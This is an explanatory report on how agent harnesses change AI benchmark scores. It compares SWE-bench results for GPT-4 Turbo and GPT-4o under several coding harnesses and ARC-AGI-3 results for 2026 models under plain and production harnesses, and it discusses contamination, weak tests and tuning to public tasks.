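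A multiple can also change with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a comparison of training methods in which replacing an older network design with a modern transformer had the same effect as using 6.3 times the compute in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Harness gains can grow or shrink as models get larger. Step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, but the written plan in Fan and colleagues' harness worked better for their smallest model than for their strongest.

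Forecasters often work in effective compute, which multiplies training compute by gains in efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains from solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier gives 26 × 9 × 26, or about 6,000 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is far lower, but they found few papers that tested techniques both separately and together. AlphaCode gives some idea of how techniques interact. Its developers added six changes one after another to a version with a billion parameters. Together, the changes raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six lowered the score when they were added.

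### Later estimates

These figures all concern models from 2023 or earlier, many of them much weaker than anything in use now. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to project the figures forward, with what they called a lot of guesswork. Most new measurements have been of other things.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. It replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve because test scores can't go above 100%. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

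Most of that work concerns changed weights, but one comparison is closer to a harness gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, using the same weights. Epoch AI attributed about half of its improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the extra thinking and half to training. An even split of a tenfold gain gives each a factor of about three, because the two factors multiply. The thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, so here a large increase in inference compute replaced a fairly small amount of training compute.

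Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a somewhat better exchange rate between tokens and training compute. To score 70% on the same kind of science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The article gives the increase as 1.4 powers of ten, which would be 25 times.) Extra tokens can make up for only so much training compute, because scores level off after a certain number of tokens. The rate also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters gained five times as much per extra token as its 20-billion-parameter counterpart, but on a customer-service test the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

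For agents, Davidson and colleagues had suggested comparing one harness with another, because plain models can score zero. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), but measured gains in money spent running the model instead of training compute. Using public results for 18 models, they found that switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one could cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of up to about 100. The size of the saving depends on the baseline, and many of the specialised harnesses would have looked far better still against a harness without tools.

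Their results also suggest that a harness's compute multiple depends on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others. On a test of scientific data analysis, a harness that let models debug their own code helped nearly all of them. A gain measured on one model may therefore be a loss on another, whereas most improvements to training methods help every model that uses them.

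None of these studies gives an up-to-date compute-equivalent gain for harnesses alone. In its 2026 review, Epoch AI still lists the 2023 figures, which it classes as a rough calculation, and says there is too little public data to estimate a reliable trend for progress after initial training. Controlled experiments would help. Epoch AI has run some for training algorithms on a small version of GPT-2, using prediction error instead of test scores, but no measure that varies as smoothly can replace an agent's success at a task.

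Recent work on harnesses has tried to separate the causes of a gain. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides a gain into overfitting to the tasks used for tuning, the effect of spending more compute on each task, and a remainder, which is the most that could carry over to new tasks. A compute-equivalent gain combines all three in one number. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares optimised harnesses directly with larger models and bigger running budgets, which avoids converting gains into training compute.

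## Coding scores of GPT-4-class models under successive harnesses

The most direct way to measure what a harness adds is to run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. In 2024, several research groups collectively did this with identical versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on a public set of programming tasks. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 18.0% to 28.3% and GPT-4o's from 18.3% to 32.0%.

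### SWE-bench and its subsets

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that someone filed on the code-sharing site GitHub and the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code.

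The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the patch resolves the issue. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so these tests check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as a success only if it passes every test.

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so most comparisons use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes and is easier than the full set. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that professional developers checked for fairness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded a task if even one found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. Reviewers thought that 38.3% of the reviewed tasks had descriptions too vague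 to work from, and that 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. Scores on different subsets are not comparable. In the same harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified.

### The scores

All GPT-4 Turbo results below come from the November 2023 version, and all GPT-4o results come from the first release, in May 2024. The corrected scores use stricter tests from a later study, described further on.

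| Model | Harness | Lite (%) | Lite, corrected (%) | Verified (%) | Average cost per Lite task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieval only | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain Linux shell | 11.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.4 | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CodeR | 28.3 | 26.7 | – | $3.09 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 18.3 | 17.0 | 23.2 | $2.53 |
| GPT-4o | Agentless, first version | 27.3 | 25.3 | – | – |
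| GPT-4o | AutoCodeRover, June 2024 version | 30.7 | 30.0 | 38.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | Agentless 1.5 | 32.0 | 30.3 | 38.8 | $0.70 |

In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with a retrieval harness to 28.3% with CodeR, a more than tenfold increase. But the retrieval harness is a very weak baseline. A search program picked files whose text resembled the issue, and the model had to write the whole patch at once, without opening another file or running anything. Its patches covered the right files on only 47% of the tasks. A plain Linux shell is a fairer baseline because it lets the model look around and run code. CodeR's gain is 26 percentage points over retrieval, 17 over the shell and 10 over SWE-agent.

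SWE-agent is a natural choice of release harness for GPT-4o because its paper came out in the same month as the model. Agentless scored nine points higher in July, and its version 1.5 added almost five more by the end of the year. However, SWE-agent's developers designed it around GPT-4 Turbo, so it may have suited GPT-4o less well, which would make the gap look larger.

GPT-4o's best score on SWE-bench Lite may be higher still, since MentatBot, a commercial harness whose code is secret, scored 38.0% with the model. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI got 33.2% from a single run of Agentless with default settings, and Agentless 1.5 later reached 38.8%.

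### What each harness changed

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) kept the model fixed and redesigned the commands it used. In a plain shell, changing several lines of a file took long, error-prone commands, and the shell didn't show the result. SWE-agent has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an edit command that replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the harness discards it and returns an error message to the model. Searches return at most 50 results, and the harness collapses all but the last five command outputs to a single line each.

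The researchers also changed these features one at a time. Without the edit command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. It fell to 15.0% without the syntax check, and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. Without a special search tool, the score was 15.7%. It was lower still, at 12.0%, with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as a human's code editor does, because the model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since three points on Lite is only nine tasks.

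*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) changed how the model finds the relevant code. The harness searches a project by its classes and methods, the named units that make up a Python program, instead of treating it as a set of text files. The model searches for a class or method by name, then uses any new names in the results for its next search. One issue in Django, a web framework, was a request for a more informative error message. The first search found two relevant methods in the class named in the issue. The issue had not mentioned either method, and one of them was the right place for the fix. Once the model has enough context, a second agent writes the patch, and tries again if the patch is malformed. The first version solved 19.0% of Lite at about $0.43 a task, a fraction of SWE-agent's cost.

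*CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined the editing commands of SWE-agent with the search commands of AutoCodeRover and divided the work among five agents. A manager picks a plan, a reproducer writes a test that triggers the bug, a fault localiser ranks suspicious code, an editor changes it, and a verifier runs the tests. The localiser ranks code higher if failing tests run it and passing tests do not, and if the file's text closely matches the issue. People wrote the plans in advance, and the harness enforces the order of the steps, so the model doesn't have to keep track of a plan or choose the next step. In a trial on 50 tasks, the full system solved 11, compared with 7 without the fault localiser and 5 without the separate agents and plans. The trial is too small to show reliably which part mattered most.

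Agentless gives the model even less freedom. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed the agent loop altogether, so the model never chooses an action or a tool. The harness takes it through a fixed sequence:

1. Locate. The model sees a tree of the project's file names and picks suspicious files, and a text search adds others. For the top three files it sees only the headings of classes and functions, and chooses which to read in full. It then names the places to edit, and the harness samples four sets of these.
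2. Repair. For each of the four sets, the model writes ten patches, giving 40 in total.
3. Validate. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The harness discards patches that break existing tests or fail the new one, and submits the most common of those that remain.

Most of the benefit of validation came from tests the model wrote. Choosing the most common patch without running any tests solved 77 of 300 tasks. Filtering with the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model's tests raised it to 96. The model's tests were unreliable. For 213 tasks, the harness found one that appeared to reproduce the bug, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' real fix. Agentless would have solved 126 tasks, or 42%, if it had always picked the best of its 40 patches.

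Agentless used about 78,000 tokens per task with GPT-4o, compared with 498,000 for SWE-agent, and solved many more tasks, so the gains did not come from making harnesses more elaborate. The successful designs all narrow down what the model reads, and most check its work by running code. Following a fixed sequence of steps can also be a disadvantage. When the issue gave no clue to the bug's location, several closed-source agents did better than Agentless, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because those agents can search the code more freely.

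### Mixed versions, tuning and unequal budgets

Public leaderboards are a risky source for these comparisons because one name can cover several models. SWE-agent (18.0%), AutoCodeRover (19.0%) and CodeR (28.3%) are all listed under "GPT-4". *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that AutoCodeRover used the January 2024 version, while the other two used the November 2023 version. The harness Aider, which scored 26.3%, used both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

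Treating two models with the same name as one can greatly overstate the harness's effect. Guo and colleagues' survey gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% on Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributes it to the harness. The lowest score dates from June 2024, and Anthropic released a new model under the same name that October. Among the entries that Yu and colleagues identify as the October version, scores run from 46.2% to 53.0%, a spread of about seven points compared with twenty in the survey.

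Developers may also have tuned their harnesses to the test tasks, all of which are public. Yang and colleagues chose SWE-agent's settings on a separate development set. Chen and colleagues set one parameter of CodeR using ten tasks from Lite, but nearly every value they tried gave the same result. The risk is greater for Agentless, because its default settings were the best of those that Xia and colleagues compared on Lite itself. In one comparison of ways to generate patches, the default was best by eight tasks.

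Agentless leads SWE-agent by 13.7 points on Lite and 15.6 on Verified. If tuning explained the lead on Lite, the lead should be smaller on Verified, which includes other tasks. This is only a partial check because the two subsets share some tasks, and developers may also have made many small decisions after looking at public results.

SWE-agent also had a smaller budget than CodeR, stopping after spending $4 on a task rather than $8, so their comparison does not meet the definition of an overhang, which requires equal budgets. The higher limit probably explains little of the ten-point gap. SWE-agent submitted 93% of its successful patches before reaching its limit, and its failed runs were longer and more expensive than its successful ones, so Yang and colleagues doubted that more money would help much. However, almost a third of all SWE-agent runs reached the limit.

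Agentless, by contrast, cost about 28% as much per task as SWE-agent. It generated 40 candidate patches but submitted only one, chosen without access to the hidden tests. Anyone with SWE-agent's budget could have run it, which makes the GPT-4o result the cleaner example of a scaffolding overhang.

Chance is less likely to explain the main results than the smaller steps between them. GPT-4o solved 41 more Lite tasks with Agentless 1.5 than with SWE-agent. If the two runs were independent samples, that difference would be about four standard errors, which luck would rarely produce. CodeR's lead of 31 tasks is about three standard errors. Agentless 1.5 solved only 14 more tasks than the first version, a difference of little more than one standard error, so this is weak evidence that the later version was better.

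### Weak tests

A patch can pass the hidden tests without fixing the bug. One issue in Seaborn, a charting library, called for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps, so a patch that crashed when just one had a gap still passed.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write additional tests and compared each submitted patch with the developers' fix. When the patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. The team also repaired the program that reads test results, which had misread test names in more than half of the tasks. Across the Lite leaderboard, they found 176 incorrect patches that had been marked correct.

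These corrections lower nearly every score in the table by one or two points but barely change the differences between harnesses. With GPT-4o, Agentless 1.5's lead over SWE-agent changes from 13.7 points to 13.3 on Lite and from 15.6 to 16.0 on Verified. CodeR's lead over SWE-agent falls from 10.3 to 9.3. Chen and colleagues had already re-scored both harnesses in a single test environment and found a difference of 10.7 points.

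Some of the remaining passes are probably wrong too. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues studied AutoCodeRover's 57 patches for the issues it had solved and judged only two thirds to be correct and acceptable. The automated corrections removed only two of the 57. If a third of every harness's successes were faulty, the gap between SWE-agent and Agentless on Lite would be about nine points instead of 14.

Some issue descriptions are also flawed. Xia and colleagues read all 300 in Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact fix, 10.0% left out necessary information, and 5.0% suggested a misleading solution. They removed these and compared the harnesses on the remaining 249 tasks. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 33.7% and SWE-agent 18.1%, a slightly larger gap than on all 300.

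### What contamination affects

SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, so AI developers may accidentally include them in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported clear evidence of this. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other AI developers to do the same.

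Memorisation is a serious problem for comparisons between models, since one may have memorised more of the answers than another. It also means that a score of 80% does not show that a model could fix 80% of similar bugs in unfamiliar code. A comparison between two harnesses on the same model is less vulnerable, because the weights, and therefore the memorised material, are identical. Memorisation alone cannot explain why one harness scores higher.

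Contamination could still distort the size of the gap between harnesses. A harness that shows the model the right file, or samples 40 patches, might give it more chances to recall a fix it saw in training. That would raise its score on SWE-bench but not its performance on new code. Contamination can also hide a gain, because a task that the model solves from memory in every harness shows no difference between them.

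OpenAI did not run this test on the 2024 models, but some evidence suggests that memory mattered less for them. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success on it. According to Xia and colleagues, SWE-bench's creators found no significant difference in results between issues from before and after GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 also scored only 2.7% when it had to write patches directly. A model that had memorised many of the fixes should have done better, although GPT-4's difficulty with the strict patch format explains part of that score.

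A leak in the test environment is a bigger problem for harness comparisons, because it can affect one harness and not another. A copy of a project may include its later history, where the model can look up the developers' fix. Epoch AI deletes this history and blocks internet access for that reason, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark.

### Narrower differences with later models

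The spread between harnesses on Verified looks much smaller for recent models. Guo and colleagues list scores of 73.2%, 76.8% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three open harnesses, compared with 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o. But the 73.2% is for Opus 4 in an updated version of SWE-agent, and the other two scores are for Opus 4.5, so the three scores don't compare harnesses on a single model.

Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness of about 100 lines of code, and 73.2% in the updated SWE-agent, a difference of 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much larger system with a web browser and its own environment for running code, a difference of only four tasks. Even the small gaps are uncertain because the amount of reasoning also varied. With a medium reasoning setting, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent. It reached 80.9% in Anthropic's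 own harness.

One likely reason for the narrowing is that newer models depend less on the harness. GPT-4 Turbo scored seven points lower with a plain shell than with SWE-agent, whereas Opus 4.5 did almost as well in a minimal harness as in an elaborate one. Another is that scores have little room left to rise. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. A correct solution may well fail on these tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. If OpenAI's figure is right, a model with no prior exposure to the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84% in any harness.

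Results from elsewhere fit the second explanation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. The scores come from leaderboard entries with different budgets and prompts, so they have many of the same weaknesses as the SWE-bench record. Controlled experiments from 2026 give better estimates. Even on Verified, the set-up still mattered for recent models. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, though it changed all three at once.

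## Harness gains on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles

The differences between harnesses shrank on SWE-bench as models improved, but they are still very large on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same set of hidden games.

### The three benchmarks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the first ARC puzzles. In 2024 he co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the benchmarks and tests new models on them.

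Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles are harder for AI. At least two untrained members of the public solved each one.

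ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but is given no rules or goal and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. A player scores 100% by finishing every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline, and using fewer earns nothing extra. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

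Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation hides the others and divides them into two sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the developers' servers, and keeps the private set for its annual competition.

### Writing programs to solve grid puzzles

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each a guess at the hidden rule. The harness ran the programs on the example grids and had GPT-4o revise the most promising failures using their output. It then chose an answer from the programs that fitted the examples best. The method solved about half of the public puzzles Greenblatt tried. On the semi-private puzzles it scored a little over 40%, whereas GPT-4o scored 5% when answering directly.

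Repeated sampling works unusually well on ARC-AGI puzzles because the harness can check each candidate program against the puzzle's example grids. A program that reproduces all of them exactly is probably right, so the harness can succeed even when very few attempts are correct. If one program in a thousand is correct, 8,000 independent attempts include at least one correct program more than 99.9% of the time. But generating 8,000 programs costs far more than generating one answer, so much of the gain came from a larger budget and does not count as a scaffolding overhang.

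Poetiq, a start-up, used a similar method on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. According to The Decoder, its harness has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the harness raised the semi-private score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. When an observer objected that the method might not work outside ARC-AGI, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was general. ARC Prize (2025) called such cycles of attempt and correction "refinement loops" and expected them to drive further progress in 2026.

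Later models beat both results without a harness. On the two older benchmarks, the foundation gives a model a puzzle and takes back an answer grid, with no tools or agent harness. In this setup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On these puzzles, the harness gave older models an early version of an ability that newer models have on their own.

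### What the plain harness left out

At first, models could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, and traced the failures to the models. The models identified what an action did but didn't infer a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or passed a level without understanding why. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the relevant mirror effect, then returned to considering whether the game was Frogger or Pong.

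OpenAI found another cause when it investigated why the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages, including early discoveries, once the history passed 175,000 characters.

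In July 2026, OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning between actions, and it compacted old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

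This is a fairly clean example of scaffolding overhang, because the model and the games were the same and the better harness used less output. The length limits were also close, since OpenAI's limit of 175,000 tokens is nearly the same as 175,000 characters when most of the text is grids. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so how much each contributed is unclear. Lost memory also can't explain every failure in the foundation's analysis, because Opus 4.7 often had almost the opposite problem and held on to a wrong theory for too long.

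GPT-5.6 Sol performed much better with a more elaborate harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe this harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). Schema makes the model treat each game as a physics problem. The model first decides which patterns on the grid are objects. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan moves.

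| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Schema | 95.4 |

The Schema result is harder to interpret than OpenAI's because Zeng and colleagues gave the model a second attempt at the games it did badly on. They ran every game once, used the model's highest reasoning setting to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the better score. Their best-known result, 99%, used the same rule with two different models, Claude Opus 4.8 and then Claude Fable 5, so it isn't the score of either one. Still, second attempts alone seem unlikely to account for a rise from 38% to 95%.

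### Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%

The most widely reported gain involved Claude Opus 5. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize reported that the model scored 30.2% in the official harness, nearly four times the previous record. Four weeks later, NVIDIA announced that an agent system called AVO had scored 100% with the same model, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. In its headline, NVIDIA presented this as raising Opus 5 from a "30% model baseline" to 100%.

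NVIDIA had built AVO as a coding agent and used it to speed up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. In one such project it ran for seven days without a break. AVO's main additions to an ordinary agent loop are a persistent memory, which carries results and conclusions forward when the context window fills up, and a supervisor, which detects long stretches without progress and steers the main agent towards another strategy. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept this system and gave it a new interface, which supplied each grid as text and listed the available actions without explaining them.

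Neither addition was clearly necessary, since an earlier harness called VISTA had also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5. VISTA ran the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent. AVO used 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542. NVIDIA thinks the memory may have reduced repeated exploration, but the two systems differ in many ways and it did not test the memory separately.

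Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source agent software, later reached 99.95% with a simpler design, described in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness writes the current grid to one file and adds it to a log of the whole game in another. The model gets basic tools to search files and run shell commands or Python. It studies the log, writes a list of planned actions to a third file, and stops. The harness carries out the actions, records what happened, including any bad moves, and calls the model again when the list is empty. Over the 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts to analyse the logs and test its ideas.

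The log does the same job as retained reasoning, but the model can look up any earlier moment exactly instead of having to remember the game. According to Strands Agents, in the research behind this design, keeping the history in a file and reading only the relevant parts used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores, one of which was Schema.

### What separates the two scores

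The 70-point gap compares 30.2% on the semi-private games with 100% on the public ones, so it doesn't measure what AVO or Strands added, and NVIDIA warns against reading it that way. It is also unclear which set is harder. In the forum discussion *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a commenter quotes the benchmark's own paper as saying that the public games are easier. In its current testing policy, however, ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper's older statement, with 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

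A rougher comparison uses only the public games, so the difference in difficulty between the two sets doesn't affect it. In the official harness, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had finished before. That brought the number finished by any model to six, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 had therefore finished five or six of the 25 public games in the official harness, and it finished all 25 in AVO, VISTA and Strands.

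The reasoning settings also differed. The foundation had little time before the release and tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at "High", while NVIDIA used another setting. Moving GPT-6 Astra from high to maximum reasoning in the plain harness added about eight points, so the setting probably explains only a small part of the gap. Tools may explain more, because the foundation does not let models run code unless it says so, whereas Strands relied on code throughout.

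The most serious doubt is whether the harnesses contain knowledge of the games. This dispute began the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, when the AI company Symbolica announced a score of 36% on the public games with its Agentica software and said the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. In a comment on lairv's post *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, Chollet answered that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former Agentica developer replied that the software was general, but that any harness has to explain how to use the tools for the task at hand. He said Symbolica had tried to make a simple and efficient interface without telling the agent any solutions.

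Both have a point. A harness can't connect a model to a game without some instructions specific to that game's interface. But ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests whether a player can work out what kind of game it is playing, so even general advice about what these games usually involve removes part of the test. The help can also be uneven. An early harness from Duke University, designed around three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

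NVIDIA says AVO received no rules or goals, and Strands Agents has published its code so that others can check. Even without rules or goals in the prompt, a harness could be tuned to the 25 public games, the same risk as with Agentless on SWE-bench. Only tests on hidden games can show whether this happened. NVIDIA did not run AVO on either hidden set, and the Strands result also covers only the public games.

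Opus 5 may also have benefited from training on similar puzzles. It was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that such training could explain part of its lead over older models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It did well when a game used common mechanics, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak result could be a fluke, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Training can't explain why the same weights score higher in one harness than in another, but it could mean that a harness brings out an ability that is strongest on games of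 this type.

### The same model on the same hidden games

Better evidence came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning between calls and compacting long histories, the two changes OpenAI had tested in July.

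| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each harness, and those results came from different reasoning settings. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum reasoning to 60 at medium. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off. Retaining earlier work evidently improved the score more than additional reasoning about each move.

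These results answer most of the objections to the Opus 5 comparison. OpenAI's developers could not have tuned the adapter to games they had not seen, and its two features are general and available to any programmer through OpenAI's interface. Extra spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the adapter was cheaper at all four settings. On the cases both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The foundation reports only one run at each setting, so the differences among the adapter's four scores may be due to chance. But a gap of 36 points or more across a whole set of games is much too large to be explained that way.

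Whether the gap counts as a scaffolding overhang depends on which harness is treated as the release harness. The gap is at least 36 points when measured from the standard harness. But OpenAI already used both features in its own products, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, so nobody had to discover anything after release. The Opus 5 case is closer to the usual meaning of the term, because an outside company published a far higher score within weeks.

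GPT-6 Astra also needed less help from its harness than GPT-5.6 Sol had. With reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38% on the public games. It reached 95% only with Schema, which explicitly instructed it to write and test a model of each game. By September, Astra did part of this without being told to. It expressed the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It still needed a harness that let it keep its conclusions.

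Verified results since then show the same pattern. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's next model was the first to score 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
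| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The gap for OpenAI's best model has fallen from 37 points to 30, but only because the standard score rose. The adapter score was already near the maximum, so a harder benchmark might show a larger gap. In the foundation's competition, where systems must run offline on private games, Tufa Labs had the best entry, which scored 72.56%. It had won an earlier stage with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize (2026). Writing code to analyse a game can therefore work on games that the harness's builders have never seen, although competition entries may also include special training.

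### Plain harness or production harness

ARC Prize keeps its harness plain for several reasons. Using the same minimal software for every company makes the comparison between models fairer and their weaknesses easier to see. The foundation also wants to measure how well a system copes with something new, and it argues that a truly general AI should not need people to build extra software for each new kind of task. If people designed a harness after studying the games, the score would partly reflect the builders' intelligence.

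OpenAI argues that a plain harness isn't neutral. The company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products always preserve that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the model under conditions few customers will encounter. The deletion may also have affected some companies' models more than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, the models were tested under different conditions even though the harness was the same.

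OpenAI has the stronger argument about retained reasoning. A model's own notes on a game contain no human knowledge of that game, and removing them tests its memory as much as its ability to learn. The foundation's argument is stronger against harnesses like Symbolica's, whose prompts people wrote for these particular games. The higher score still matters to anyone who wants to know what a model could be made to do, even if human work produced part of the gain, as long as the method also works on new games.

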